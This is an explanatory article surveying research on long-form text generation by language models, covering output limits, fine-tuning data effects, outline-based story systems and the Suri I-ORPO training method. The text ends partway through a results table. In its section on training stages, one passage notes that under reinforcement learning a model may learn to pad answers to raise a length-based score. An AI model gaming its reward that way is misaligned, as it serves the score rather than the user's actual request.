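# Getting language models to write very long texts: task decomposition, self-lengthening and multi-constraint training

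## Output length and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user gives it a request, and it writes an answer using patterns it learned from a very large body of human writing. Most answers people want are short, but long-text generation deals with reports, thesis chapters, novellas and novels that run to thousands or tens of thousands of words. Its central quantity is output length, the number of words or tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the answer to one request.

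The subject drew new attention in 2024 because models could read 100,000 tokens, about as much as a novel, but their answers stopped at around 2,000 words even when the request was for 10,000 (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, *LongWriter*, 2024). In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) report that outputs have since grown from a few thousand words to tens of thousands, and they test methods on stories of up to 100,000 words. They also note that length alone doesn't make a novel. Each new passage has to fit with all the earlier characters, events and planted clues, so the work of keeping the story consistent grows faster than the story does.

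Bai and colleagues found that over 1% of prompts in WildChat, a public log of conversations between users and ChatGPT, explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words. At that rate, a service handling a million prompts gets more than 10,000 such requests. The true demand may well be higher, because the 1% excludes people who asked for something like "a full business plan" without giving a number, and people who had already learned that the models stopped early had little reason to ask for more. However, WildChat's users chose to have their conversations logged, so the figure may not apply to all chatbot users.

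### Tokens, words and the end of an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. A token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, and the tokenizer splits long words into several tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it uses. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

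The number of words per token varies between models, sometimes by a lot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification sheet for one of the company's models, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words on Anthropic's current tokenizer and about 750,000 on the earlier ones. A limit of 128,000 tokens that used to allow about 96,000 words therefore now allows about 71,000, roughly a quarter fewer. This is why Bai and colleagues count words (characters, for Chinese) instead of tokens. Comparing two results on output length requires checking which unit each one uses.

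A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and everything it has written so far. The software around the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The vocabulary includes an end token, which marks the answer as complete, and the writing stops when the software picks it.

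This procedure neither sets a length in advance nor counts words, so a request for 10,000 words can only work by shifting probabilities, above all the probability of the end token at each step. If a model has learned mostly from answers of a page or two, the end token can become likely as soon as the text reads like a conclusion, whatever length the user requested. Because sampling is random, the same request can also produce answers of quite different lengths.

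Every token also becomes input for the ones after it, which makes long texts harder to keep consistent. If a character has a brother on page 3, then on page 40 the model has to pick that detail out of everything it has written so far. If it gives the character a sister instead, the mistake becomes part of the text it continues from.

### Three limits on length

People often confuse three things that can limit the length of an answer: the context window, the maximum output and the length the model actually writes when asked.

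The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can work with at one time, including the request, any attached documents and the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and up to 128,000 for output.

The maximum output is a cap that the provider puts on the length of a single answer. The software cuts off an answer when it reaches the cap, even mid-sentence, so the cap is a safety stop and a poor way to control length. Wan and Chen, for example, reject any chapter that reached the cap, even when its word count is in the range they wanted.

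Output caps are now high. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cap of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company recommends for demanding reasoning and long tasks. The older Claude Opus 4 had a cap of 32,000. OpenAI's *Compare models* also lists 128,000 for the company's most capable model. The limits and prices on that page match those in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList for the model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026.

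Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available a week earlier, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Its limits in the table below come from a third-party site, AI Toolbox, so they are a little less trustworthy than the others, though they exactly match those that Google's *Gemini models* gives for the older Gemini 3 Pro. The table also includes Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its limits come from Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* and apply to Google's hosted version. People who run the model on their own machines can set their own output cap, within the limits of the context window.

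| Model | Context window (tokens) | Maximum output (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | AI Toolbox |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 262,144 | 128,000 | Google Cloud |

For batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, Anthropic allows even longer outputs, up to 300,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and several older models. On the current tokenizer that is about 166,000 words, the length of a long novel. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and those tokens ordinarily count toward the same limit, so the text the reader gets may be shorter.

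Users can't tell from any of these numbers how long an answer will be, because that depends on the model's training. The only way to find out is to ask for long texts and measure their length. Bai and colleagues did this in 2024 with the caps at or near their highest settings. They confirmed that the models had produced the end token before any answer reached its cap.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Wan and Chen asked two recent models for stories of 10,000 words in a single call and accepted anything within 20% of the target. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts met that standard, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. By Google's ratio, 10,000 words is between 12,500 and 17,000 tokens, a small fraction of the caps in the table, so the cap probably isn't the reason for the misses. Instead, these models are poor at length following, which means matching the length of an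 output to the length requested, and this ability varies greatly between models.

### How developers train a model

Training happens in stages, and the stages have different effects on length.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including very long text, but it isn't yet good at answering requests. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

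In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example instructions, each with an example answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but every example now also shows where an answer should end. Bai and colleagues trace the 2,000-word ceiling to this stage. Their models had been trained on much longer sequences in pretraining, but the longest answers in the SFT data effectively set the maximum output length. Many SFT datasets also consist of answers that other language models wrote, so a ceiling in one generation of models passes to the next.

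The obvious remedy is to add longer training examples, but good long texts are scarce, and ones paired with a matching instruction are far scarcer. Wan and Chen add that the compute needed for training rises with the square of the length. By that rule, an example ten times as long takes a hundred times as much compute, so reaching novel-length output through training alone would take a great deal of it.

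Preference tuning usually comes after SFT. Its training data gives two answers to each instruction instead of one, with a label for the better answer, and training makes answers like the better one more probable relative to the worse. Work on long texts often uses one of two methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself during this training, so that it doesn't lose too much of what it already does well. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds the comparison to SFT itself and needs no frozen copy. Both methods are weak for long writing because one label on a whole text carries very little information. Two 10,000-word stories differ in hundreds of ways, and the label doesn't identify which differences mattered.

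A reward model scores texts so that developers can train another model to write texts that score higher. Developers typically have people choose the better of two answers, many times over, and train the reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores. It can then score any number of new answers without further human effort, but those scores may be unreliable, particularly if people compared short answers and the new ones run to 10,000 words.

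Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train the model. The model writes answers, a reward model or ordinary code scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can be, or include, a check on whether the word count falls in the requested range. This is useful for long writing because nobody has to supply a collection of good 20,000-word answers for the model to copy. However, the model can learn to do whatever raises the score, so it may pad its answers if the scoring gives extra credit for length.

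In evaluation, a model judge is a language model that grades or compares texts in place of human readers, who would need more than an hour to read a single text of 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge and instructed it to ignore length, which they scored separately. The same model can serve as a reward model in training and as a judge afterwards. When it does both in one experiment, a higher grade is weak evidence of better writing, because the training optimized for that judge's scores.

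### The main approaches

Research since 2024 has repeatedly used three approaches to get models to write longer texts. Task decomposition splits a writing task into parts, has a model write each part in a separate call, and joins the results. Self-lengthening expands a model's own drafts and then trains the model to write the expanded versions directly. Multi-constraint training teaches a model to write long texts from instructions that contain many constraints on content, style, format or length.

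Decomposition and fine-tuning are easy to combine. For example, Bai and colleagues used decomposition to produce 6,000 long answers, then fine-tuned models on them so that the models could write a long answer in a single call instead of many.

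## Before mid-2024: stories written from outlines and answers that stopped at 2,000 words

Researchers were using task decomposition years before anyone measured a 2,000-word limit on model output. The language models of the time strayed from the subject of a story within a few paragraphs, and writing a plan first helped keep them on it.

### Stories written from outlines

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, collected 303,358 stories, averaging 734 words, from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others write stories for it. They trained one model to write a premise and another to turn a premise into a story. The story model tended to make little use of its premise, because the next word is much easier to predict from the last few words than from the premise. So they froze that model and trained another on top of it, which could learn what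 the frozen one had not, chiefly the link between the story and its premise.

In a blind comparison of 400 pairs, raters preferred the two-step stories 67% of the time over stories from a model that worked without a premise. But the generated stories were only 150 words long, to make rating easier, so the result is weak evidence about long texts. The comparison also overstates the benefit of planning, because the two-step system wrote its stories with a different and larger model (255 million parameters against 126 million). A year later, *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019), by the same three researchers, added another layer between premise and story, such as a summary or a list of ten key phrases.

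By 2022 the models were far better, but they could still process only a small amount of text at once. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with a context window of 1,024 tokens. By the middle of such a story, the beginning no longer fitted in the window. Re3 therefore builds a new request for every passage.

In the planning step, GPT-3 expands a short premise into a setting, up to three characters and an outline of three points. In the draft step, it writes four passages of 256 tokens for each point. Each request contains the relevant character descriptions, the outline points already covered, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the full text of the previous passage. GPT-3 writes several versions of each passage, typically ten, and in the rewrite step two small models pick the one that best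 fits the preceding text and the outline, without revising its sentences. The edit step keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age, job and relatives, and has GPT-3 correct any new passage that contradicts the list. A story of about 3,000 tokens took around 450 calls, which processed 128,000 tokens and cost a few dollars.

Raters compared these stories with ones that GPT-3 wrote by continuing from the premise and the most recent text. They judged 60.0% of Re3's stories to have a coherent plot, against 45.7% for the other method, and 64.0% to be faithful to the premise, against 44.0%. Re3's stories also scored higher on interest, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

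Yang and colleagues then removed one step at a time and compared each reduced version with the full system. Without the plan, 46.7% of stories were coherent, against 63.3% for the full system. Without the rewrite step, 42.3% were coherent, against 56.0%. Removing the edit step made no real difference (60.3% against 57.3%), probably because the system was bad at finding contradictions. Given one consistent and one contradictory story, its detector rated the contradictory one as more suspect only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

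These ratings are noisy. Raters were told to read quickly or skim and to spend about five minutes on a pair of stories totalling more than 4,000 words. Their agreement was 0.07 on coherence and 0.05 on faithfulness to the premise, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such noise doesn't favour either system, so Re3's advantage is probably real. However, the coherence ratings only reflect how a story seems to someone skimming, who could easily miss a character changing jobs between pages.

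Re3's outlines were also very thin, and the drafts didn't always follow them. In one story, the outline had Jaxon fall in love with Shannon, but the draft had him propose to her friend Hannah before it returned to the plan. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to fix both problems in *DOC*. DOC expands each outline point into two to five smaller events, then expands most of those again, attaching a setting and a list of characters to each. The stories average about 3,500 words.

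DOC adds a controller, a small model that works alongside the large one to keep the draft on the outline. At each token, the controller estimates whether the passage so far matches the current outline item and raises the probability of tokens that improve the match. The researchers trained it partly on passages that start on topic and then switch to text from elsewhere in the same story, to teach it to penalise drifting. The control starts at zero for each outline item and gets stronger until the passage has covered that item. If the control is too strong, the writing becomes narrow and repetitive.

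Raters judged 67.6% of DOC's passages coherent, against 45.1% of Re3's, and DOC also scored clearly higher on interest and on faithfulness to the outline. However, the passages were only 1,000 to 1,500 words long, so these percentages don't measure whether a whole story is coherent. Only 58.5% of the lowest-level outline events appeared in or next to the passage where they belonged, though that was much better than the 37.8% without the controller. Yang and colleagues also found stories in which a character's name or gender changed.

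Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *RecurrentGPT* that a fixed outline limits how long a story can get, so their system has no overall outline. At each step, ChatGPT writes 200 to 400 words of the story, three short plans for what could come next, and an updated summary of recent events in 10 to 20 sentences. A second prompt has the model stand in for a human author, picking one of the plans and revising it. The system also stores every earlier passage on disk and retrieves the few most relevant to the plan for each new passage. A detail from the first page can therefore return much later, even though the whole story is never in the model's context window.

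Both the stored passages and the running summary helped. Raters found the full system's science fiction stories more coherent than those from a version without the stored passages, by 71.3% to 27.8%, and more coherent than those from a version without the running summary, by 65.1% to 31.0%. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a stronger model, gave a similarly large gain.

RecurrentGPT also beat Re3 and DOC in every genre, but DOC was tested without its controller, which needs more access to the model's token probabilities than ChatGPT offered. The longest stories tested were about 6,000 words, although the paper's title refers to "(arbitrarily) long text". Unlike a fixed outline, RecurrentGPT's design does nothing to steer a story toward an ending.

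The table gives the main ratings. Each row is a separate comparison with its own raters, so the numbers can't be compared between rows.

| System | Story length (words) | Compared with | Judged coherent | Judged interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re3 | 2,000–2,500 | GPT-3 continuing its own text | 60.0% vs 45.7% | 54.3% vs 45.0% |
| DOC | about 3,500 | Re3 | 67.6% vs 45.1% | 60.1% vs 39.4% |
| RecurrentGPT (science fiction) | about 6,000 | DOC without its controller | 59.3% vs 38.1% | 66.1% vs 30.7% |

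In all three systems, a single call wrote at most a few hundred words, so the designers did not need to know how much a model could write in one go.

### Asking for 10,000 words in one call

By 2024, a model with a context window of 100,000 tokens could hold an entire novella in context while writing it, so many of the methods for summarising and retrieving earlier passages looked unnecessary. It seemed possible that a user could get 10,000 words just by asking for them.

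Bai and colleagues tested this with a small set of requests they named LongWrite-Ruler. It has eight instructions: a novel about a teenage heroine, an article on the Roman Empire, a paper on climate change and the economy, and a travel guide to China, each in English and in Chinese. They asked for each at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words, and sent the resulting 48 requests to eight models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three versions of GPT-4 and four open-weight models, including two from Meta's Llama family.

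Average output length rose with the requested length at first, then levelled off at around 2,000 words for all eight models. It fell for requests above 10,000 words because the models refused more often.

The 2,000 figure is rough because it averages English words with Chinese characters, which aren't equivalent units, and it doesn't show the large differences between models. On a separate set of 120 writing requests, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 291 words when the requested length averaged 294, but only 778 when it averaged 2,477 and 907 when it averaged 8,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the existing models on requests for the longest texts, averaging 2,399 words.

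No answer reached its output cap, so the caps weren't the cause. Three of the four proprietary models had a cap of 4,096 tokens, or about 2,500 to 3,300 English words by Google's ratio. They couldn't have written 10,000 words, and a company that caps answers at that level has little reason to train its model to write longer ones. But answer length also levelled off for GPT-4o mini, which had a cap four times as high, and for the open-weight models, which the researchers set to 32,000 tokens.

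Other researchers found much the same limit. In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on ten requests, and all four struggled to pass 2,000 words. In March 2025, *WritingBench* (2025) still put the typical limit at about 3,000 tokens, or 1,800 to 2,400 words, with two exceptions among the models it tested. In *LIFEBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 97.0 out of 100 when the request set a maximum length, 72.6 when it set a minimum and 49.1 when it named an exact length. A model that tends to stop early will do well on maximums even if it has little control over length. Wan and Chen's results show that some newer models do much better at 10,000 words.

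If models stop because they pick the end token too soon, a simple remedy is to block that token until the answer reaches a minimum number of tokens. Common software for running language models has a setting for this. Quan and colleagues set the minimum high and randomly varied the other decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token, including how random the choice is and how strongly it penalises repetition. They also tried beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. GPT-4o then graded the texts, and human raters scored only the top 1%.

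The texts got longer, but the human scores fell sharply after about 2,000 words. The raters saw only the best 1%, as selected by GPT-4o, so unlucky random settings probably don't explain the drop unless GPT-4o selected poorly. The end token is therefore only part of the problem. A model that can't stop after writing a conclusion has to continue from it, and its training contained few examples of how to do that well.

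The models may still have been capable of good long texts. After further training on longer answers, one of them, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote well past 2,000 words without losing quality.

### Did the training examples set the limit?

Bai and colleagues concluded from a controlled experiment that fine-tuning data limits how long a model's answers can be. They started with GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and 180,000 example conversations from the GLM-4 chat model's fine-tuning data. They made three training sets from these conversations, keeping only examples with answers of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and asked each copy for texts of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words.

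| Longest answer allowed in training (words) | Share of the examples kept | Longest output (words, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 1,800 |

The maximum output length closely followed the cap, and the average also rose at every requested length. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across different models, because the researchers varied the data and started from the same base model each time.

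The training sets in the last two rows differ by only 1.9% of the original examples, around 3,400 conversations with answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Adding these conversations doubled the maximum output but barely changed the average length of the training data, so the limit seems to depend on the longest answers rather than the average length.

Still, the experiment covers one model and three caps, with a single training run reported for each. The filter also changed the mix of requests, because long answers mostly come from requests for things like essays, reports and stories. A 500-word cap therefore removes many of the essays, and the model's shorter outputs may result from training on fewer of them. A cleaner experiment would keep the essay requests and shorten their answers. Extending the result from GLM-4-9B to the other models in the probe is also an inference, because OpenAI and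 Anthropic don't publish their fine-tuning data.

Other results in the same paper contradict the strictest version of the claim, that a model can write as much as its single longest example. The full set of 180,000 conversations contains roughly 180 answers longer than 2,000 words. That is evidently too few, because a model trained on the full set still scored zero on length for requests of 4,000 words or more, meaning its answers were less than a third of the requested length.

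Even thousands of long training texts aren't always enough. Bai and colleagues added 6,000 human-written texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, using instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes an instruction that could have produced an existing text. The resulting model again scored zero on requests for 4,000 words or more, and did slightly worse overall than the model trained without the extra texts. They attribute these results to messy web pages and instructions that didn't resemble real users' requests.

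Quan and colleagues got the opposite result with the same technique. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 6,000 human-written texts with backtranslated instructions raised its length score from 3.4 to 58.3 out of 100. One likely reason is that they had rewritten the instructions to state a length. They report that existing datasets, which lacked suitable length requirements, had produced results far below expectations. But they also used a different base model and different texts, so their result doesn't isolate the cause. A Llama model they trained on backtranslated texts reached only 18.5 and often repeated itself.

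*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that stated lengths matter. Chen and colleagues examined the 6,000 long answers that Bai and colleagues had produced with the decomposition method AgentWrite, and found that 71% of the instructions never mentioned a length. Other answers badly missed the length requested; in one case the user wanted 50,000 words and the answer had about 16,000. Chen and colleagues kept only the 666 examples whose answers came close to a stated length.

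They then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on different mixtures. They scored length on a scale where an exact match gets 100 and an answer under a third or over four times the requested length gets 0.

| Training data | Length score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 48.9 |
| All 6,000 long answers, plus 6,000 general examples | 52.8 |
| All 6,000 long answers, plus 180,000 general examples | 64.6 |
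| The 666 matched answers alone | 70.4 |
| The 666 matched answers, plus about 13,000 general examples | 75.6 |

The set of 666 answers scored well above the full set of 6,000, even though it is a subset and so can't contain a longer answer. The mixtures also differ in the amount of general data and the number of passes through it. That evidently matters too, since the two rows with all 6,000 answers are 12 points apart, but the 666 answers on their own still beat both.

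These experiments support a modified version of the original claim. Fine-tuning data does seem to set the limit, but the limit depends on how many long answers the data contains and whether their instructions asked for that length. If the instructions don't mention a length, the model can learn that answers are sometimes long, but not that "write 8,000 words" should produce 8,000 words. Encouragingly, 666 examples had a large effect. That is far too few to teach a model to write, so it must mostly have had the ability already.

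However, better examples don't give a model a way to count. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) treats counting as a separate problem. It uses an external program to insert the current length at the ends of sentences while the model writes. Models fine-tuned on texts containing these counts controlled their length more precisely. Other work from 2026 points to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, as another reason outputs miss their target length.

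## June 2024: Suri trains a model to follow many constraints in one long text

People who ask for a long text usually specify more than a topic and a word count. For a story, they may also specify the narrator, setting, tone and ending. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) trained a model to follow about ten such constraints in a text of several thousand words. They released the work in June 2024, two months before Bai and colleagues published their experiments on the 2,000-word limit. Some existing datasets had long answers and others had instructions with several constraints, but Pham and colleagues found none with both, so they built one, also called Suri.

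### Writing the instruction after the text

Training examples usually begin with an instruction, and a person or a model then writes the answer. Instruction backtranslation instead starts with an existing human text, which serves as the answer, and has a model infer the instruction. The length of the answers therefore isn't limited by how much current models can write.

Pham and colleagues collected 20,000 English texts of 2,048 to 5,024 words each: 6,656 fan fiction stories, 6,698 texts from a book collection called Books3, and 6,646 web pages such as blog posts and obituaries. The web pages were already in that range, but the researchers cut longer stories and books to fit. They used 10,000 examples for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

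They then gave each text to GPT-4-turbo and asked it to infer what instructions the author might have followed. The model returned a main goal and a list of about ten constraints. Some concern content, such as "describe a supportive mother and absent father" (an example from the prompt), some concern style, such as using short, choppy sentences for emphasis, and some mix the two. About 56% apply to large parts of the text and the rest to one specific point. They asked for the constraints in the order in which the text covers them, so the list also serves as a rough outline. Backtranslation cost about $2,000 in total.

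Three annotators checked 30 of the instructions against the human texts they were derived from. They judged that the texts fully satisfied 87% of the constraints and partially satisfied the rest, so a realistic ceiling for a model on this kind of test is probably closer to 87% than to 100%.

Backtranslated instructions also differ from ordinary requests. They average about 411 tokens, and few users would describe a text in that much detail before it was written. Quan and colleagues later found that instructions from user logs were more varied.

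### Corrupting instructions instead of comparing answers

Fine-tuning on these pairs alone produced texts that were often incoherent and missed constraints near the end of the list. Preference tuning would be the usual next step, but it requires people to compare long answers, which Pham and colleagues considered too difficult and expensive. A reader has to check every constraint across thousands of words while also judging whether the text is coherent and informative.

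In Suri's own evaluation, annotators were paid 16 dollars an hour and needed 20 to 25 minutes to check one text against its constraints. At that rate, getting one person's opinion on two answers to each of the 10,000 training instructions would take more than 6,600 hours and cost over 100,000 dollars.

So the researchers kept the human text and changed the instruction. GPT-4-turbo edited every constraint slightly so that the text no longer satisfied it, and left the main goal unchanged. In the example included in its prompt, a first-person narrator becomes a third-person one, and a demand for cliffhangers at the end of each chapter becomes a ban on them. One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the edits by hand and confirmed that they were small and contradicted the original constraints.

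This needs no human comparisons, and the difference between the two sides is known exactly, unlike the differences between two long answers. But the training data contains only good human texts, so it gives the model no examples of repetitive or contradictory long answers to move away from.

### The I-ORPO loss

Pham and colleagues based their training method on ORPO, which adds a comparison between preferred and rejected answers to SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne designed it to fix a side effect of SFT (*ORPO*, 2024). When they trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a dataset, the rejected answers became more probable too, because SFT has no penalty for them. Similarly, a model trained to reproduce a story from its true instruction may also become more likely to produce it from a corrupted one, since most words in a story are easy to predict from the words just before them.

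ORPO compares two answers to one instruction. Instructional ORPO, or I-ORPO, compares one answer under two instructions. Let y be the human text, x⁺ its true instruction and x⁻ the corrupted one. Training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ × odds-ratio loss

odds-ratio loss = −log σ( log [ odds(y | x⁺) / odds(y | x⁻) ] )

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

The SFT loss trains the model to reproduce y from x⁺. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Pham and colleagues set λ, the weight of the comparison, to 0.4. In ORPO, P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the nth root of the product of the probabilities of all n tokens in the text. *RainbowPO* (2024), which brings several preference-tuning methods into one framework, describes this averaging as a form of length regularization.

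Suppose the average token probability is 0.20 under the true instruction and 0.18 under the corrupted one. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.250 and 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.220, and their ratio is about 1.139. The sigmoid of log 1.139 equals 1.139/2.139, or about 0.532, so the odds-ratio loss is −log 0.532 ≈ 0.63. If the two probabilities were equal, the loss would be 0.69. If the probability under the corrupted instruction fell to 0.10, the loss would be 0.37.

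The averaging is essential for long texts. If the average probability per token is 0.20 under the true instruction and 0.18 under the corrupted one, a 5,000-token text is about 10²²⁹ times more probable under the true instruction. A loss based on whole-text probabilities would already be practically zero, so the model would learn nothing from the comparison. However, averaging also weakens the effect of constraints that apply only to a short passage. If a corrupted constraint halves the probability of 100 tokens out of 5,000, the loss is about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 it would be with no difference.

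Pham and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They first tried adjusting all of its parameters, but this failed. In one run recorded in Weights & Biases' *Orpo*, a log of these runs, the odds ratio rose as intended, but the gap between the probabilities of the two instructions also widened, and the model wrote poor texts. The researchers then switched to LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They stopped after two passes through the data because further passes made the outputs longer but also more repetitive.

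The researchers also simplified the I-ORPO training data, including only one constraint in each instruction to make the contrast between instructions clearer. The SFT model trained on instructions with varying numbers of constraints. The I-ORPO model trained on one constraint at a time, but they tested it on about ten at once.

### Longer texts and better discrimination

When asked for 5,000 tokens, the original Mistral model wrote about 1,100 on average, while the fine-tuned SFT and I-ORPO models wrote about 4,800 and 5,100. Most of the increase therefore came from training on long human texts, and I-ORPO's comparison of instructions added little. The test is weak evidence that the models follow length instructions, because every request named the same length, which was typical of the training texts.

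Repetition rose too. Some five-word sequence appeared at least three times in 24% of the I-ORPO texts and 29% of the SFT texts, compared with 12% of the original model's texts. Longer texts have more room for repeats, though, and the rate didn't increase after the first 2,048 tokens.

The clearest gain was in ranking accuracy, which measures how often a model gives a human text a higher probability under its true instruction than under the corrupted one. Random guessing would score 50%. Pham and colleagues varied how many constraints the instructions included and how many they corrupted. They also trained a second SFT model on single-constraint instructions to match the I-ORPO setup.

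| Constraints included | Constraints corrupted | I-ORPO | SFT | SFT, one constraint | Original Mistral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99% | 90.6% |
| All | Half | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94% | 92.1% |
| All | One | 98.3% | 91.0% | 65% | 90.4% |
| Half | Half | 99.9% | 97.8% | 96% | 79.7% |
| One | One | 98.4% | 81.2% | 76% | 62.5% |

With a single constraint, I-ORPO scored 98.4% and SFT 81.2%. The second SFT model did even worse, so I-ORPO's advantage comes from the comparison in its loss, not from the single-constraint format.

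But ranking accuracy is almost exactly what I-ORPO trains for, and GPT-4-turbo corrupted the test instructions in the same way as the training ones, so the model may have learned a shortcut. If corrupted instructions have a recognisable style, such as more negations, the model could lower the probability of any text that comes after one, regardless of whether the text satisfies the constraint. Pham and colleagues list the effect of surface features as an open question. One way to test for the shortcut would be to pair each corrupted instruction with a text that satisfies it. A model that relies on the shortcut would still assign that text a higher probability after the original instruction.

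The researchers also showed each model a text with both instructions and asked directly which instruction had produced it. Every model, including the one trained with I-ORPO, always chose whichever instruction came first. The I-ORPO model couldn't use whatever it had learned about matching texts to instructions to answer the question.

### Readers found no more satisfied constraints

Pham and colleagues had people check whether the models' texts met the constraints, because GPT-4o's ratings matched the annotators' only 39% of the time. Two annotators judged 30 texts from each model, averaging about 4,000 words, against a total of 321 constraints.

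The annotators found that the I-ORPO texts satisfied 68% of the constraints and the SFT texts 67%, and that both models missed 16% entirely. But when they compared how the two models had handled a constraint, they preferred I-ORPO for coherence 72% of the time, for informativeness 73% and for enjoyment 67%. They complained of repeated ideas, confusing plots and missing conclusions in the SFT texts, and found the I-ORPO texts more natural, though sometimes inconsistent or wordy.

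A text can satisfy a constraint without handling it well. One instruction asked for a lecture on English architecture that introduces the Black Death as a pivotal event. A single sentence might satisfy that constraint, but a better lecture would explain what the plague did to landowners, tenants and their houses. This probably explains how I-ORPO could win on quality while satisfying the same number of constraints.

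More surprisingly, the model became much better at telling genuine instructions from corrupted ones, but not measurably better at following them. One likely reason is that ranking only requires the model to score a finished human text, while writing requires it to find a place for each of ten constraints and continue from its own earlier passages, mistakes included. Training on one constraint at a time gave it no practice in combining them. If it learned to spot corrupted instructions by their style, that would not help when every instruction is genuine.

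The evaluation could also have missed a small improvement. With 321 constraints, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be chance, and the true margin is wider because constraints on the same text aren't independent. Like Re3's raters, the annotators also agreed little more than they would by chance. Their agreement was 0.0 on the SFT model's constraints, 0.2 on I-ORPO's, and between 0.0 and 0.1 on the preference questions.

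As with Re3, the overall preference still counts despite the low agreement. If each annotator favoured I-ORPO in around 70% of cases, but not in the same cases, agreement would also be close to zero. The result therefore supports a general advantage for I-ORPO, but doesn't establish which text is better in any particular pair.

A larger gap is that nobody checked the original Mistral model's texts in this way. They were much shorter, but they might have satisfied just as many constraints. Without that comparison, the study shows that the fine-tuned models follow most constraints in long texts, but not that training on Suri made them better at it.

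### Truncated stories and copyrighted books

The annotators noticed that the SFT model sometimes left a story unfinished and so missed its last constraints. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the training texts. They had cut many of them off before the original ending, and a model trained on such texts can learn to stop in the middle of a plot. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the I-ORPO model trained on the same texts and wrote coherent endings. The released code lets other researchers restore the full texts.

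Copyright is harder to fix. Books3 contains over 170,000 books, some still in copyright, according to Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024). In 2023, Gizmodo reported that The Eye, a site that hosted the collection, took it down after a notice from the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance. Pham and colleagues still used it for a third of Suri, but they released only the titles and identifiers of those books. GitHub's *Suri* (2024), the project's code page, offers a script that rebuilds the missing texts for anyone who already has a copy of Books3, but everyone else can reproduce only two-thirds of the dataset.

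Training on books may also affect their authors' income, which matters because US courts consider the effect on a work's market when deciding whether copying it is fair use. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested how well models and trained writers could imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Both expert and general readers preferred the models' passages once the models had been fine-tuned on an author's books. The concern is weaker for Suri, which takes a few thousand words from each of many books and doesn't aim to imitate anyone.

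Public-domain books would avoid most of the legal risk. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* describes one source, Institutional Books 1.0, with 242 billion tokens. But most public-domain books are old, so a model trained on them could pick up dated prose.

### Low scores on later tests

Bai and colleagues soon tested the I-ORPO model on LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing requests very different from Suri's. Suri-I-ORPO's overall score, the average of its length and quality scores, was 56.6 out of 100, the lowest of the models they tested.

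| Model | Overall | Length | Quality | Overall, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
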